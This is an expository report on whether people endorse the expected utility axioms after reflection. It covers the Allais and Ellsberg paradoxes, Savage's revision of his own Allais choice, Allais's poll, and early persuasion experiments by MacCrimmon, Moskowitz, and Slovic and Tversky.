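# Whether people endorse the expected utility axioms after reflection

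## The axioms and the choices that violate them

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how a rational person chooses when outcomes are uncertain. The person assigns each possible outcome a number, its utility, multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, adds up the products and takes the option with the highest total. Few people find this rule obvious, so its defenders derive it from a short list of simpler rules about preference, the axioms, which they expect a reasonable person to accept on inspection. But many people who find the axioms reasonable also make choices that violate them. When they notice a violation, do they change the choice or reject the axiom?

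The question matters only if the axioms are more than a description of behaviour. The statistician Leonard Savage argued in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954) that an axiom can be read empirically, as a prediction of what people do, or normatively, as a test of consistency much like a rule of logic. He thought the axioms were crude predictions and wanted them mainly "to police my own decisions". A hasty choice that breaks an axiom does not refute it as a norm, just as a slip in reasoning does not refute logic. It is harder to dismiss a considered violation, which is a pattern of choice that breaks an axiom and that the chooser keeps after understanding the conflict.

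### Preference, gambles and utility

A person prefers one option to another, roughly, if they would take it when those were the only two options. Savage wanted to determine preferences from decisions rather than introspection. This makes indifference hard to identify, because an indifferent person still has to take one of the options. His test was to add a small bonus to each option in turn and see whether the person always chooses the one with the bonus, though he conceded that the tester must already know what counts as small.

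A gamble is a list of outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ that add up to 1. A utility function u attaches a number to each outcome, and the expected utility of the gamble is

p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

Utility in this sense is any assignment of numbers to outcomes under which the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. It does not measure pleasure. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so one may set the utility of the worst outcome at 0 and that of the best at 1.

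Two axioms concern the ranking as a whole. Completeness means that for any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that someone who finds a first gamble at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, also finds the first at least as good as the third. Savage admitted he could not really refute a person who said such postulates offended their taste. He could only describe his own reaction when he caught himself preferring f to g, g to h and h to f. He felt uncomfortable, much as he did when he found his beliefs contradictory, and when he looked at the three preferences side by side, he had no trouble reversing one of them.

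First-order stochastic dominance is a weaker and less disputed principle. One gamble dominates another if, for every sum of money, it gives at least as good a chance of winning that sum or more, and a better chance for at least one sum. An 11% chance of $500,000 dominates a 10% chance of $500,000. Savage similarly said that if every ticket pays at least as much in a second lottery as in a first, virtually nobody would rather hold a ticket in the first. Anyone who maximises expected utility and prefers more money to less respects dominance. In the problems below, neither option dominates the other, so a person can violate the other axioms without choosing a dominated option.

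### The independence axiom and the reduction of compound lotteries

The independence axiom applies to gambles with known probabilities. Take two gambles p and q and mix each with the same third gamble r, in the same proportion. The mixing must not change which of the two the person prefers. Mongin, in *The Allais paradox*, states it as follows, for any α strictly between 0 and 1 and with ≽ for "at least as good as":

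p ≽ q if and only if αp + (1 − α)r ≽ αq + (1 − α)r.

One can picture the mixture as a two-stage game. A spinner first sends the player to r with probability 1 − α, in which case the choice between p and q makes no difference. Otherwise, the player faces p or q exactly as before. So adding r seems to give no reason to change one's preference between p and q.

This reasoning would fail for ordinary goods. A person may want left shoes more when they own more right shoes, because the two are useful together. But with gambles, the player gets either the result of r or the result of p, never both, so neither can make the other more useful. Fishburn and Wakker report in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* that the economist Paul Samuelson hesitated over the axiom until 1950, when thinking hard about the words "mutually-exclusive" convinced him. They also show that John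 von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who revived expected utility in the 1940s, never stated the axiom. It was implicit in the way they combined utilities, and others wrote it out a few years later.

The theory relies most on independence. A person's preferences satisfy independence, completeness, transitivity and continuity if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks gambles as the person does. Continuity is a technical condition requiring, roughly, that if one gamble is better than a second and worse than a third, some mixture of the second and third is exactly as good as the first.

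The two-stage picture relies on one more assumption, the reduction of compound lotteries. A compound lottery is a gamble whose prizes are themselves gambles. Someone who has an 11% chance of entering a second draw, and a 10/11 chance of winning that draw, wins with probability 0.11 × 10/11 = 0.10. Under reduction, the person treats this gamble as equivalent to a single draw with a 10% chance of winning. Mongin points out that the usual mathematics builds this in without comment, because it represents both gambles by the same list of numbers. A real person may not notice that the gambles are equivalent, or may notice and still value them differently.

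### The sure-thing principle

Because probabilities are not always available, Savage worked with acts, which specify what a person gets in each possible state of the world. An event is a set of these states. He introduced his sure-thing principle with the example of a businessman who is thinking of buying a property before a presidential election. The businessman would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he decides to buy without knowing who will win.

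The formal version, which Savage called P2, concerns two options that give the same result if some event occurs. What that shared result is must not affect the choice between them. In the notation of Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, fEh is the act that gives the results of f if event E occurs and those of h if it does not. Then for all acts f, g, h and h′ and every event E,

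fEh ≽ gEh if and only if fEh′ ≽ gEh′.

Baccelli and Hartmann note that Savage's informal principle was wider than this, because it also supported a separate postulate that learning which event has occurred should not reverse a person's ranking of the outcomes themselves. Most writers now use "sure-thing principle" for P2 alone, as this report does. Baccelli and Hartmann also show that, for a person with complete and transitive preferences, P2 is equivalent to a form of the businessman's reasoning. In this form, the person divides the possibilities into cases and compares f with g in each one, holding the results in the other cases the same for both. If f is at least as good as g in every case, then f is at least as good overall. A person with such preferences who rejects P2 therefore cannot keep this form of reasoning in full.

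Independence and the sure-thing principle look like the same idea, and writers of the 1950s often confused them. They are different in two respects. Independence is about mixing probability distributions, while the sure-thing principle is about acts and events and makes no mention of probability. The sure-thing principle is also weaker when it stands alone. Fishburn and Wakker explain that, given ordering, continuity and at least three events that matter to the person, it is equivalent to ranking acts by a sum

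V₁(f₁) + V₂(f₂) + … + Vₙ(fₙ),

where fⱼ is what the act pays if event j occurs and Vⱼ is the value the person puts on such payments in that event. Expected utility is the special case in which every Vⱼ is the same utility function multiplied by the probability of event j. A farmer to whom money matters more after a failed harvest than after a good one, in a way that no single utility function for money captures, may satisfy the sure-thing principle and still not maximise the expected utility of money.

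The two conditions become equivalent when the events are finely divisible and have known probabilities, and the person cares only about the probability of each prize under an act. The proof of the less obvious direction starts from n equally likely events. Rearranging the prizes among these events doesn't change the probability of any prize, so the person must be indifferent to the change. That can hold for every act only if all the functions Vⱼ are the same up to a constant. Setting u = nV then turns the sum into an average of utilities with weights of 1/n, which is expected utility. Continuity extends the result to other probabilities.

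### The Allais problem

The French economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known counterexample in 1952, with prizes of 100 million and 500 million francs. According to Mongin, Allais meant it as an argument about the "rational man" and not, as later became the usual view, as a finding about how people in fact behave. Savage restated it in dollars. The first choice is between these two:

- Gamble 1: $500,000 for certain.
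- Gamble 2: a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing.

The second choice is between these:

- Gamble 3: an 11% chance of $500,000, otherwise nothing.
- Gamble 4: a 10% chance of $2,500,000, otherwise nothing.

Many people choose Gamble 1 in the first choice and Gamble 4 in the second. In the first, they can have a large fortune for certain, and a chance at a larger one does not seem worth even a small risk of getting nothing. In the second, the chances of winning are nearly equal, and Gamble 4's prize is five times as large. Choosing the safer option when it is certain, but the riskier one when both options are unlikely to pay, is called the Allais pattern.

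To show the conflict, Savage imagined a lottery with a hundred numbered tickets, one of which the organiser draws at random.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Within each choice, the last column is the same for both gambles. Without that column, the first two rows are identical to the last two. Under the sure-thing principle, a person who chooses Gamble 1 over Gamble 2 must therefore choose Gamble 3 over Gamble 4.

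The algebra leads to the same place. Let u($0) = 0, u($2,500,000) = 1 and u($500,000) = x. Preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 requires

x > 0.10 + 0.89x, so 0.11x > 0.10 and x > 10/11.

Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 requires

0.10 > 0.11x, so x < 10/11.

No value of x satisfies both conditions, because the safer gamble's advantage is 0.11x − 0.10 in both choices and so cannot be positive in one and negative in the other. For the same reason, expected utility also excludes the reverse pattern, Gambles 2 and 3. People can have different values of x without violating the axioms. A cautious chooser with x = 0.95 takes Gambles 1 and 3, and a bolder one with x = 0.8 takes Gambles 2 and 4.

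Does the Allais pattern break the independence axiom as well? Only with help from reduction, as Mongin shows. Let L be a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $2,500,000 and a 1/11 chance of nothing. Each of the four gambles then becomes a two-stage lottery:

- Gamble 1: an 11% chance of receiving $500,000 and an 89% chance of receiving $500,000.
- Gamble 2: an 11% chance of playing L and an 89% chance of receiving $500,000.
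- Gamble 3: an 11% chance of receiving $500,000 and an 89% chance of nothing.
- Gamble 4: an 11% chance of playing L and an 89% chance of nothing.

Independence makes both choices depend on whether the person prefers $500,000 to L, which is why the threshold for x is 10/11. But someone could accept independence for two-stage lotteries and deny that Gamble 2, as first described, is the same gamble as its two-stage version. If they choose Gambles 1 and 4 for that reason, they are rejecting reduction rather than independence.

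The ticket table contains a similar step. Gamble 3 was originally described as an 11% chance of $500,000, which doesn't specify which eleven tickets win. If the winning tickets are 12 to 22, Gambles 3 and 4 no longer share a column of 89 losing tickets. Fishburn and Wakker therefore hold that the table is legitimate only for someone who cares about the probabilities of the prizes and not about which tickets carry them. Most people would readily agree that only the probabilities matter, but this is an extra premise, and an experimenter who shows a subject the table has assumed it.

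### The common-ratio problem

Choices can also violate independence in the common ratio problem, which has no shared column. In Fishburn and Wakker's version, the first choice is between $100 million for certain and a 98% chance of $500 million. The second is between a 1% chance of $100 million and a 0.98% chance of $500 million. The second choice divides both chances of winning by 100, so their ratio stays the same.

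Someone may take the certain $100 million in the first choice and the chance of $500 million in the second. If the utility of nothing is 0, that of $100 million is y and that of $500 million is 1, the first choice requires y > 0.98, while the second requires 0.0098 > 0.01y, or y < 0.98. The second pair of options is the first pair with each option mixed with a 99% chance of nothing, so reversing the preference violates the axiom.

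### Ellsberg's three-colour urn

In the Allais problem, the person knows every probability, and the contradiction is about utility. Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* presents a case in which the contradiction is about probability. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. The person bets on the color of one ball drawn at random, choosing first between "red" and "black", then between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow".

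| | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Bet on black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Bet on red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Bet on black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

(Black and yellow together make up 60 balls.)

People often choose red over black, but black or yellow over red or yellow. The two pairs of bets differ only in the payoff for yellow, which is the same for both bets within each pair, so these choices violate the sure-thing principle. Suppose the person assigns probabilities R, B and Y to the three colours. With utility 1 for $100 and 0 for nothing, the first choice requires R > B. The second requires B + Y > R + Y, so B > R. Since R is known to be 1/3, the person would have to think the probability of black is both below and above 1/3. Changing the prize does not remove the contradiction, because its utility multiplies both sides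 of each inequality.

The bets people choose have known chances of winning, exactly 1/3 for red and exactly 2/3 for black or yellow, while the chances for the other two bets could lie anywhere in a range. Ellsberg called the quality of information that differs between these bets ambiguity, and it depends on the amount, type, reliability and degree of agreement of the information a person has. People are ambiguity averse when they prefer bets with known probabilities to bets with unknown ones and no single set of probabilities can explain their preferences. Simple pessimism about prizes cannot explain these choices, since all four bets have the same best and worst results.

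### Three reactions to a conflict

Suppose a person chooses Gambles 1 and 4, sees the table and agrees that the choices conflict with the sure-thing principle. They may then revise a choice, reject the principle, or keep both the choices and the principle.

*Revising the choice.* A person can revise by switching from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 or from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, and the axioms don't determine which switch is right. Savage, who at first chose Gambles 1 and 4 himself, thought that a person who revises may be correcting an error. If so, the person has accepted the axiom on its merits. But people also change their answers because they think the experimenter wants them to, which psychologists call a demand effect. Someone who was nearly indifferent between the gambles might choose differently the second time for no reason. The table could also cause the switch by drawing the person's eye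 to the first two columns, without any argument about how much the shared column should count. A revision that came about in any of these last three ways would not show that the person endorses the axiom.

*Rejecting the axiom.* Savage wrote that anyone who keeps preferences that violate an axiom after thorough deliberation must abandon or modify it. He recalled that Daniel Bernoulli had replaced the rule of maximising expected money with that of maximising expected utility for a similar reason. If a violation survives reflection, Ellsberg wrote, an observer might infer that the axiom is unacceptable as a norm in such cases, or that it fails to predict reflective choice. He added a third inference, which he attributed to the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, that people need more drill in the axioms. This third inference is fair only if the person has misunderstood something. One must also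 ask which axiom the person has rejected. In the Allais problem it could be the reduction of compound lotteries, and several later theories permit the Allais pattern by weakening independence while keeping a complete and transitive ranking.

Or the person may not be rejecting any axiom, because the prizes in the table leave out something they care about. Savage gave the example of a flier who risks his life on a stunt, apparently for nothing but actually to convince his colleagues of his courage. His choice no longer conflicts with the axioms once the description of the outcomes includes that aim. Savage also saw a danger in this move, because someone who redescribes the outcomes freely enough can reconcile any choice with the theory, which then rules nothing out.

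A person may leave the conflict unresolved, still finding the axiom convincing and still wanting Gambles 1 and 4. Savage thought such a discrepancy intolerable in a normative theory, but people can tolerate a good deal of inconsistency. Ellsberg described Raiffa as someone whose intuitions violated the axioms in the urn problems, and who felt guilty about it and went back to further analysis. Such a person still wants to resolve the conflict. Another may regard the axiom as a good rule with exceptions they cannot yet state, and a third may see the inconsistency but not think it worth removing. All three would choose Gambles 1 and 4 again, as would someone who had rejected the axiom, so an experimenter has to ask for their reasons to tell them apart.

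## Savage's reversal of his own Allais choice

Savage's first answers to the Allais problem violated his own sure-thing principle. He later changed one of the two answers and explained his reasoning step by step in *The Foundations of Statistics*. That record makes the case worth studying closely, although the evidence is only one expert's introspection about his own theory.

### The Paris conference of 1952

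From 12 to 17 May 1952, the French national research centre (CNRS) held a conference in Paris on decisions under risk. Mongin, who studied the proceedings, describes two camps. Most of the Americans, including Savage and Samuelson, defended expected utility, while Allais and two other French engineers, Massé and Morlat, attacked it. The camps hardly disagreed about how people choose. Samuelson said he no longer defended the theory as a description of behaviour and would defend it as a norm. Allais answered that the only question was whether a rational man should follow it. Savage presented his axioms as principles that "nobody would like deliberately to contravene".

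Outside the conference sessions, Allais gave Savage one or more choice problems, and Savage's answers violated expected utility. *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020) places the exchange in a lunch break. The evidence for what Allais asked is indirect. According to Mongin, the paradox does not appear in the proceedings, and Allais wrote it up only that summer, in a memoir published in 1953. The historians Jallais and Pradier accept the common view that he tried it on Savage in Paris, and they doubt that he had circulated it earlier. A popular account, *A Million for Sure*, says Allais devised his questions in the run-up to the conference. The two accounts could both be true if he kept the questions to himself until then. Savage credits Allais with the example but doesn't mention Paris or lunch. He says only that he "immediately" preferred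 Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3.

Allais was not the only one with such examples. Savage also credits Morlat, who had put a grimmer one to the conference. Mongin reprints it:

- Option A: a 1% chance of the guillotine, a 49% chance of 1,000 francs and a 50% chance of 2,000 francs.
- Option B: a 2% chance of the guillotine, a 48% chance of 1,000 francs and a 50% chance of 1,000,000 francs.
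- Option C: a 49% chance of the guillotine, a 1% chance of 1,000 francs and a 50% chance of 2,000 francs.
- Option D: a 50% chance of the guillotine and a 50% chance of 1,000,000 francs.

Morlat reported that many men whom others thought reasonable preferred A to B but D to C, and he did not find this unreasonable. Moving from A to B adds one percentage point to the risk of death and turns a 50% chance of 2,000 francs into a 50% chance of a million. Moving from C to D makes the same changes, so expected utility requires anyone who prefers A to B to prefer C to D as well. None of the four options is certain, so a taste for certainty cannot fully explain such violations.

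When Savage answered Allais, his choices violated axioms that he had already adopted as norms. In his conference paper, he already doubted that people generally follow the axioms, and he defended them for their appeal as rules of conduct. Mongin rejects the suggestion, made by some later writers, that Savage and his allies began to treat the axioms as norms only after Allais's examples had refuted them as descriptions.

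### Savage's reasoning on the ticket table

Savage allowed that people could decide against the principle. He wrote that someone who has tentatively accepted a normative theory must study the situations in which it seems to lead them astray, and decide in each case whether to keep their first impression or accept what the theory implies. He expected deduction to be of little help. Mongin compares this procedure to reflective equilibrium, the method in moral philosophy of adjusting general principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together.

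Using the ticket table, Savage set aside tickets 12 to 100, where his choice makes no difference in either problem, and concentrated on tickets 1 to 11, where the two problems are "exactly parallel". In both, he has to decide whether to trade an outright gift of $500,000 for a 10-to-1 chance (a probability of 10/11) of winning $2,500,000.

Savage thought the reduction of both problems to this one question had "a claim to universality, or objectivity", but he attributed his own answer, that he would keep the gift, to "purely personal taste". That answer agreed with his original preference for Gamble 1 in the first problem. In the second, it meant preferring Gamble 3 to Gamble 4, so he reversed his choice.

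By switching from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, Savage lowered his average winnings from $250,000 to $55,000. The sure-thing principle required him to change one of his two choices, but his own taste determined which one. Someone who preferred a 10/11 chance of the larger prize to the smaller prize for certain could follow the same steps, keep Gamble 4 and switch from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2.

Savage consulted his taste while looking at the table, which may have affected his answer. With tickets 12 to 100 set aside, Gamble 3 looks like a certain $500,000, although it pays nothing on those 89 tickets. He was therefore comparing a sure fortune with a gamble, as in the first Allais problem, and this comparison invites the caution that people usually show there. A defender of the Allais pattern can object that such caution should not guide the choice between Gambles 3 and 4, since neither offers security.

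Savage described the change as correcting an error. He conceded that in one important sense preferences cannot be in error, because they are subjective, but he held that in another sense they can, and gave an example. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to have a radio installed, because the new total of $2,228.41 seems only slightly higher. Then he reflects that if he already had the car, he would certainly not spend $93.85 on a radio.

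The example resembles the Allais problem, but it does not show what the error is. Dietrich and colleagues suggest that one psychological mechanism produces both, by making a difference seem smaller when it separates two large numbers. An extra $93.85 seems small on top of $2,134.56 but considerable on its own. Similarly, a 90% chance of missing a fortune seems hardly worse than an 89% chance, while a 1% chance seems much worse than none. Savage trusted the comparison with zero in both cases and did not say why. It is equally possible that people overreact to small amounts, and some economists use this to explain the extreme caution of experimental subjects about small bets.

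### Can reasoning make a person satisfy an axiom?

The philosopher John Broome has argued that writers on rationality tend to describe only what rationality requires, and seem to assume that anyone who knows a requirement can reason their way to satisfying it. Dietrich and colleagues chose Savage's report to test this criticism because Savage described a process of reasoning as well as a requirement.

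In Broome's account, a requirement such as transitivity is a condition on the attitudes a person holds at one time. Reasoning is an activity in which the person calls some of their attitudes to mind and forms a new one from them, following a rule that seems right to them even if they cannot state it.

Broome sees several obstacles between accepting a requirement of rationality and coming to satisfy it. A person may accept a requirement but have no rule of reasoning that leads to it, and believing that a rule would be useful does not make its steps seem right. They might instead reason that rationality requires them to prefer x, and so intend to prefer x. But Broome doubts that people can take up a preference by intending to, at least if preferring x means judging it better or wanting it more. Many requirements also forbid combinations of attitudes, so a person who violates one has to lose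 an attitude, whereas reasoning, as Broome understands it, only creates them. In earlier work, the same three authors had shown formally that, within Broome's model, reasoning can satisfy requirements to add an attitude to those one already has, but not requirements to be without one.

Savage's reversal looks vulnerable to this last point, because he had to gain a preference for Gamble 3 over Gamble 4 and also lose the opposite one. Dietrich and colleagues reconstruct what happened in four stages:

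1. Savage comes to the table with the preferences he formed on first hearing the problems, for Gamble 1 over Gamble 2 and for Gamble 4 over Gamble 3.
2. Looking at the table, he finds that he prefers Gamble 3 to Gamble 4 on the assumption that the ticket is between 1 and 11. On the assumption that it is between 12 and 100, he is indifferent, because both gambles pay nothing. He also regards a ticket between 1 and 11 as a real possibility.
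3. From these attitudes he concludes that he prefers Gamble 3 to Gamble 4, with no assumption about the ticket.
4. He now has two contradictory preferences about Gambles 3 and 4. When he sees them side by side, the older one disappears.

At stage 3, Savage reasons in Broome's sense. His premises are about gambles and tickets, and none is a belief about what rationality requires. He uses the sure-thing principle as a rule for deriving one preference from another, and the rule seems right to him. He does not have to intend to have a preference, and he does not claim to have removed his old one by argument. The old preference disappears automatically at stage 4, and he only observes it happen. The three authors therefore conclude that Savage escapes Broome's criticism.

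Stage 4 is the least secure part of the reconstruction. Savage did not describe it for the Allais gambles, so the authors borrow it from his remarks about circular preferences, where he found on inspection that he no longer held at least one of the three preferences. Yet he wrote that he still felt "an intuitive attraction" to his original Allais choices. The authors answer that Savage came to approve of one preference and not the other, and that he continued to approve of it even while the original wording attracted him to Gamble 4. Nothing in his report suggests that he reached this approval by reasoning. The argument gave him a second preference that contradicted the first, but no grounds for deciding which one to keep.

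### Why an observer cannot make the same correction

This gap matters to economists who want to correct other people's choices. Much of behavioural welfare economics, the field behind "nudge" policies, tries to work out what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. The aim is to make people better off by their own standards. But a violation of an axiom shows only that two choices are inconsistent. To correct one of them, an economist must find a fault in how the person formed that preference, and nearly everyone must agree that it is a fault.

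Dietrich and colleagues find no such fault in Savage's preference for Gamble 4. His reaction was immediate and involved no reasoning, so he did not reason badly. He also did not give in to something he recognised as a temptation. The problem stated every prize and probability plainly, and he seems to have understood them. He may have failed to notice how Gambles 3 and 4 compare if the ticket is between 1 and 11, but noticing this over lunch would only have given him the two conflicting preferences sooner.

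In their view, Savage preferred the second answer because he approved of the table as a way of looking at the problem. His approval is easy to understand, since he had built his theory from acts and states of the world, which are the rows and columns of such a table, and had derived probabilities from preferences between acts. Other people may not share it. Suppose an economist guides someone through the same steps, and the person agrees that the lottery represents the gambles, forms the same conditional preferences and finds the inference convincing. The person now has two contradictory preferences and may not give up the older one. Even if they do, it may return when they reread the original wording.

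The authors consider whether economists could turn Savage's method into a structured interview. Its advantage would be that it uses each person's own standards rather than a universal idea of error. But it would produce consistent preferences only for people who approve of a description of the problem under which their preferences are consistent. The argument is about what an observer can know without asking the person. It doesn't prove that the Allais pattern is free of error, because a person may have made a mistake that nobody else can identify.

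### Allais's reply and his poll

Allais denied that a rational person had to follow Savage. Mongin reconstructs his argument from Allais's 1953 article. Allais held that deriving expected utility from axioms could not show that it was rational, because one can ask whether the axioms are rational too. He offered two definitions of rationality. Under the abstract definition, a rational person pursues consistent ends by appropriate means, which Allais took to require ordering the options, using objective probabilities where they exist, and respecting dominance. Someone who chooses Gambles 1 and 4 can meet all three conditions.

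The alternative, which Allais called an "experimental definition of rationality," is to observe the choices of people who are generally considered rational. He thought that a very prudent person who knew the probability calculus well might choose Gambles 1 and 4 with good reason. In Mongin's interpretation, Allais's rational man chooses after full reflection, follows general rules that he is prepared to answer for, and does not change his mind when an opponent argues with him. Allais gave himself as an example. Like Savage's testimony, his is an interested expert's report of his own reflection, but it supports the opposite conclusion.

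Allais replied to the ticket table itself only in 1979, using an objection that Ole Hagen had published in 1972. Hagen pointed out that the parallel between the two problems depends on which tickets win, and disappears if Gamble 4's winning tickets are 91 to 100 instead of 2 to 11. Mongin considers Savage's argument specious for this reason. That seems too harsh, because a single parallel arrangement is enough for anyone who cares only about the probability of each prize. As Dietrich and colleagues observe, Savage took it as self-evident that the arrangement doesn't matter. The objection does have force for people who compare what they won with what the other gamble would have paid on the same ticket, as theories of regret propose.

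The philosopher Patrick Suppes (1959), in *Review of Maurice Allais, Critique des Postulats et Axiomes de l'École Américaine*, agreed with Allais that axioms like Savage's do not properly define rationality. Logicians can check their rules of inference against an independent definition of validity, roughly that a valid conclusion holds in every possible world in which the premises hold. Suppes knew of no serious attempt to define rationality in a comparable way. But he thought Allais's own abstract definition was too vague to do this, and that its supposed consequences did not follow from it. Treating those consequences as axioms would give a weaker theory than the Americans already had, and Suppes wanted a stronger one.

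Savage had likened his axioms to rules of logic, but this comparison creates a difficulty for him. A logician who calls an inference mistaken can show that it is invalid, but Savage could support calling his original choice mistaken only by appealing to the sure-thing principle, which Allais disputed, and to his own approval of the answer it gave him.

Allais tried to apply his experimental definition through what he called a poll. Mongin reports that Allais posted a questionnaire to selected correspondents later in 1952 and gave a shorter version to members of his Paris seminar. He kept 53 postal responses and 49 seminar responses for analysis. When his own book came out in 1954, Savage knew only that Allais had announced an inquiry among "prudent, educated people". Allais published no results until 1979, and then only a selection. On the Allais problem, 46% of the answers violated expected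 utility, a smaller share than on his other counterexamples.

The figure is hard to use. Allais designed the questionnaire mainly to measure how strongly people prefer some sums of money to others, and gave the counterexamples about a dozen lines in a note. The two groups answered slightly different questions. Allais chose the respondents himself, largely decision theorists and students whose judgement he trusted, and Mongin doubts that reputation or exam success is a sign of rationality. Even if we accept Allais's selection, more than half of the answers to the Allais problem were consistent with expected utility. At most, the poll suggests that people Allais considered rational disagreed with one another. They also answered two years before Savage published his ticket table, so the poll does not show how many would have kept their choices after working through his argument.

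Savage's case shows that a person who has not misread the gambles can still revise an Allais choice, for reasons they can state and by a rule they accept. It is a poor guide to how many other people would do so, because Savage had a theory to defend. Dietrich and colleagues think he felt bound in good faith not to recommend a principle that his own considered preferences contradicted. Changing his preference for Gamble 4 let him keep recommending the principle. Someone without that commitment could follow the same argument, still prefer Gambles 1 and 4, and give up the principle, as Savage said they would then have to.

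## Early experiments that argued with subjects, 1968 to 1979

Savage and Allais each had a theory to defend, and they reached opposite conclusions after reflecting on the same problem. In four papers from 1968 to 1979, researchers put the problem to people who had no such stake. They gave subjects reasons for and against the choices that break the axioms, to find out whether people would stand by those choices. Most of this work consisted of persuasion experiments, in which the researcher gives subjects an argument against their own choices and lets them choose again.

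The four papers disagree. Mongin covers all of them in his history of the Allais problem. He reports that subjects in the first moved towards expected utility under questioning, and he describes its result as "paradox dissolved". He counts the paradox as upheld in the other three, although one of them also contained a second experiment with no clear result.

### MacCrimmon's business executives

In *Descriptive and Normative Implications of the Decision-Theory Postulates*, MacCrimmon (1968) examined whether people follow the postulates of a theory of choice based on personal probability and utility, and whether they accept them as norms. He tested five postulates, each with its own experiment. Mongin reports that the 38 subjects were business people, who could pass for expert decision makers, and that the problems were simplified financial examples. MacCrimmon credited Allais with the paper's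 leading idea, which resembles Allais's experimental definition of rationality.

The experiment on independence used a variant of the Allais problem. It ran as follows, with the gambles numbered as in Savage's version:

1. Subjects chose between Gambles 1 and 2, and then between Gambles 3 and 4.
2. They read two "prepared answers", supposedly written by other subjects in a similar experiment. One answer took Gambles 2 and 4 and defended them with a version of the independence axiom. The other took Gambles 1 and 4 and appealed to the value of certainty. Subjects wrote down which answer they selected and why. They then went through the whole process again with minor variations.
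3. The experimenter interviewed each subject face to face. He checked that they had understood the experiment and asked them to evaluate the two justifications, along with any others they had thought of.

Both answers supposedly came from other subjects, so neither carried the experimenter's authority. Both included Gamble 4 and differed only in the choice between Gambles 1 and 2, so neither supported Gambles 1 and 3, the pair Savage had settled on. A cautious executive who found the axiom convincing therefore had to select either an answer that followed the axiom but included a gamble he disliked, or one that included gambles he liked but violated the axiom.

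The answer on Allais's side also gave only part of his case. It relied on certainty, which only Gamble 1 offers. Allais also had a more general argument, which Mongin reconstructs: an 11% chance of a fortune means something different to a person when the other 89% brings the same fortune than when it brings nothing. This argument can apply even when no option is certain, as in Morlat's guillotine problem. Mongin doubts that people think of it while choosing, because it compares gambles from two separate problems. He thinks they are more likely to arrive at it afterwards, when they try to justify their choices.

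During the interviews, MacCrimmon's subjects moved towards the axiom. The movement is hard to interpret because the same interview tested understanding, drew out further reasons and recorded the subject's final position. Mongin points out that an experimenter may believe he is only explaining what an answer means while the subject takes the explanation as an argument for it. Suppose the interviewer asks whether an executive has noticed that both options pay the same in one of the columns. The question is a fair check on comprehension, but it is also the main step in Savage's argument, and the executive may conclude that he ought to ignore the column.

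An executive who ended up agreeing with the axiom might have understood it for the first time, or might have deferred to the experimenter. One way to tell would be to check whether each subject's final choices matched his stated reasons. Mongin notes that MacCrimmon reported the general shift but not how many of those who shifted made choices that matched their reasons.

Another difficulty is that MacCrimmon specified the states of the world in which each option paid each amount, much as Savage did with numbered tickets, instead of stating only the chance of each prize. This makes the test of independence closer to a test of the sure-thing principle. It also shows subjects the shared result before anyone has argued that it should not count. Mongin believes that this choice compromised the results, though not the general approach.

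### Moskowitz and discussion among subjects

Moskowitz's 1974 study adapted MacCrimmon's design but dropped the interview. Instead, subjects chose, read prepared answers, discussed them freely with one another and then chose again. According to Mongin, they moved towards expected utility at the final stage, but a significant proportion kept their Allais choices.

Because the subjects discussed the argument as a group, their revisions can't be explained by an interviewer leading them through it one at a time. Social pressure could still explain them, because people can defer to a confident member of the group as easily as to an experimenter. Discussion also makes the subjects less independent. If one person explains the axiom well and persuades four others, the researcher records their revisions separately even though they all depend on the same speaker.

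Moskowitz also compared different visual ways of presenting the same choice problem. Mongin sees this as an early form of research on framing effects, in which people respond differently to equivalent descriptions of one choice. If a new layout is enough to change someone's answer, then a change that follows an argument may be partly due to how the argument was laid out rather than to its reasoning.

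### Slovic and Tversky's two experiments

The psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, also writing in 1974, took the objection to MacCrimmon's interviews seriously and did not interview their subjects. In their first experiment, 29 subjects made hypothetical choices, read an argument and chose again. Slovic and Tversky also went back to stating the Allais problem in probabilities alone, without assigning prizes to states of the world.

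Each subject read an argument against their own choices. Those who had violated expected utility read one in Savage's style, and those who had followed it read one in Allais's style. Savage's argument is that the result shared by both options gives no reason to be cautious in one problem and bold in the other. Allais's is that certainty, which only the first problem offers, has a value of its own.

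Unlike an experiment that argues only for the axiom, this arrangement lets a researcher see the effect of compliance in both directions. A demand effect should make subjects give way to whichever argument they receive, so violators would move towards the axiom and the other subjects away from it.

Mongin reports that 17 of the 29 subjects, or 59%, made Allais's choices, Gambles 1 and 4, in the final round. But this total combines two groups. Some subjects may have made these choices at the start and kept them after reading Savage's argument. Others may have followed expected utility at first and switched after reading Allais's argument. Only the first group resisted an argument for the axiom. The second group adopted the violation after reading only the case for it.

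The sample is also small. If the 29 subjects were a random sample from a larger population, a conventional 95% interval for the share who would make the Allais choices would run from about 41% to 74%. The experiment is good evidence that these choices do not disappear once people have read an argument, but it cannot establish that most people would make them. This is one reason later researchers repeated it with real payments and a larger sample.

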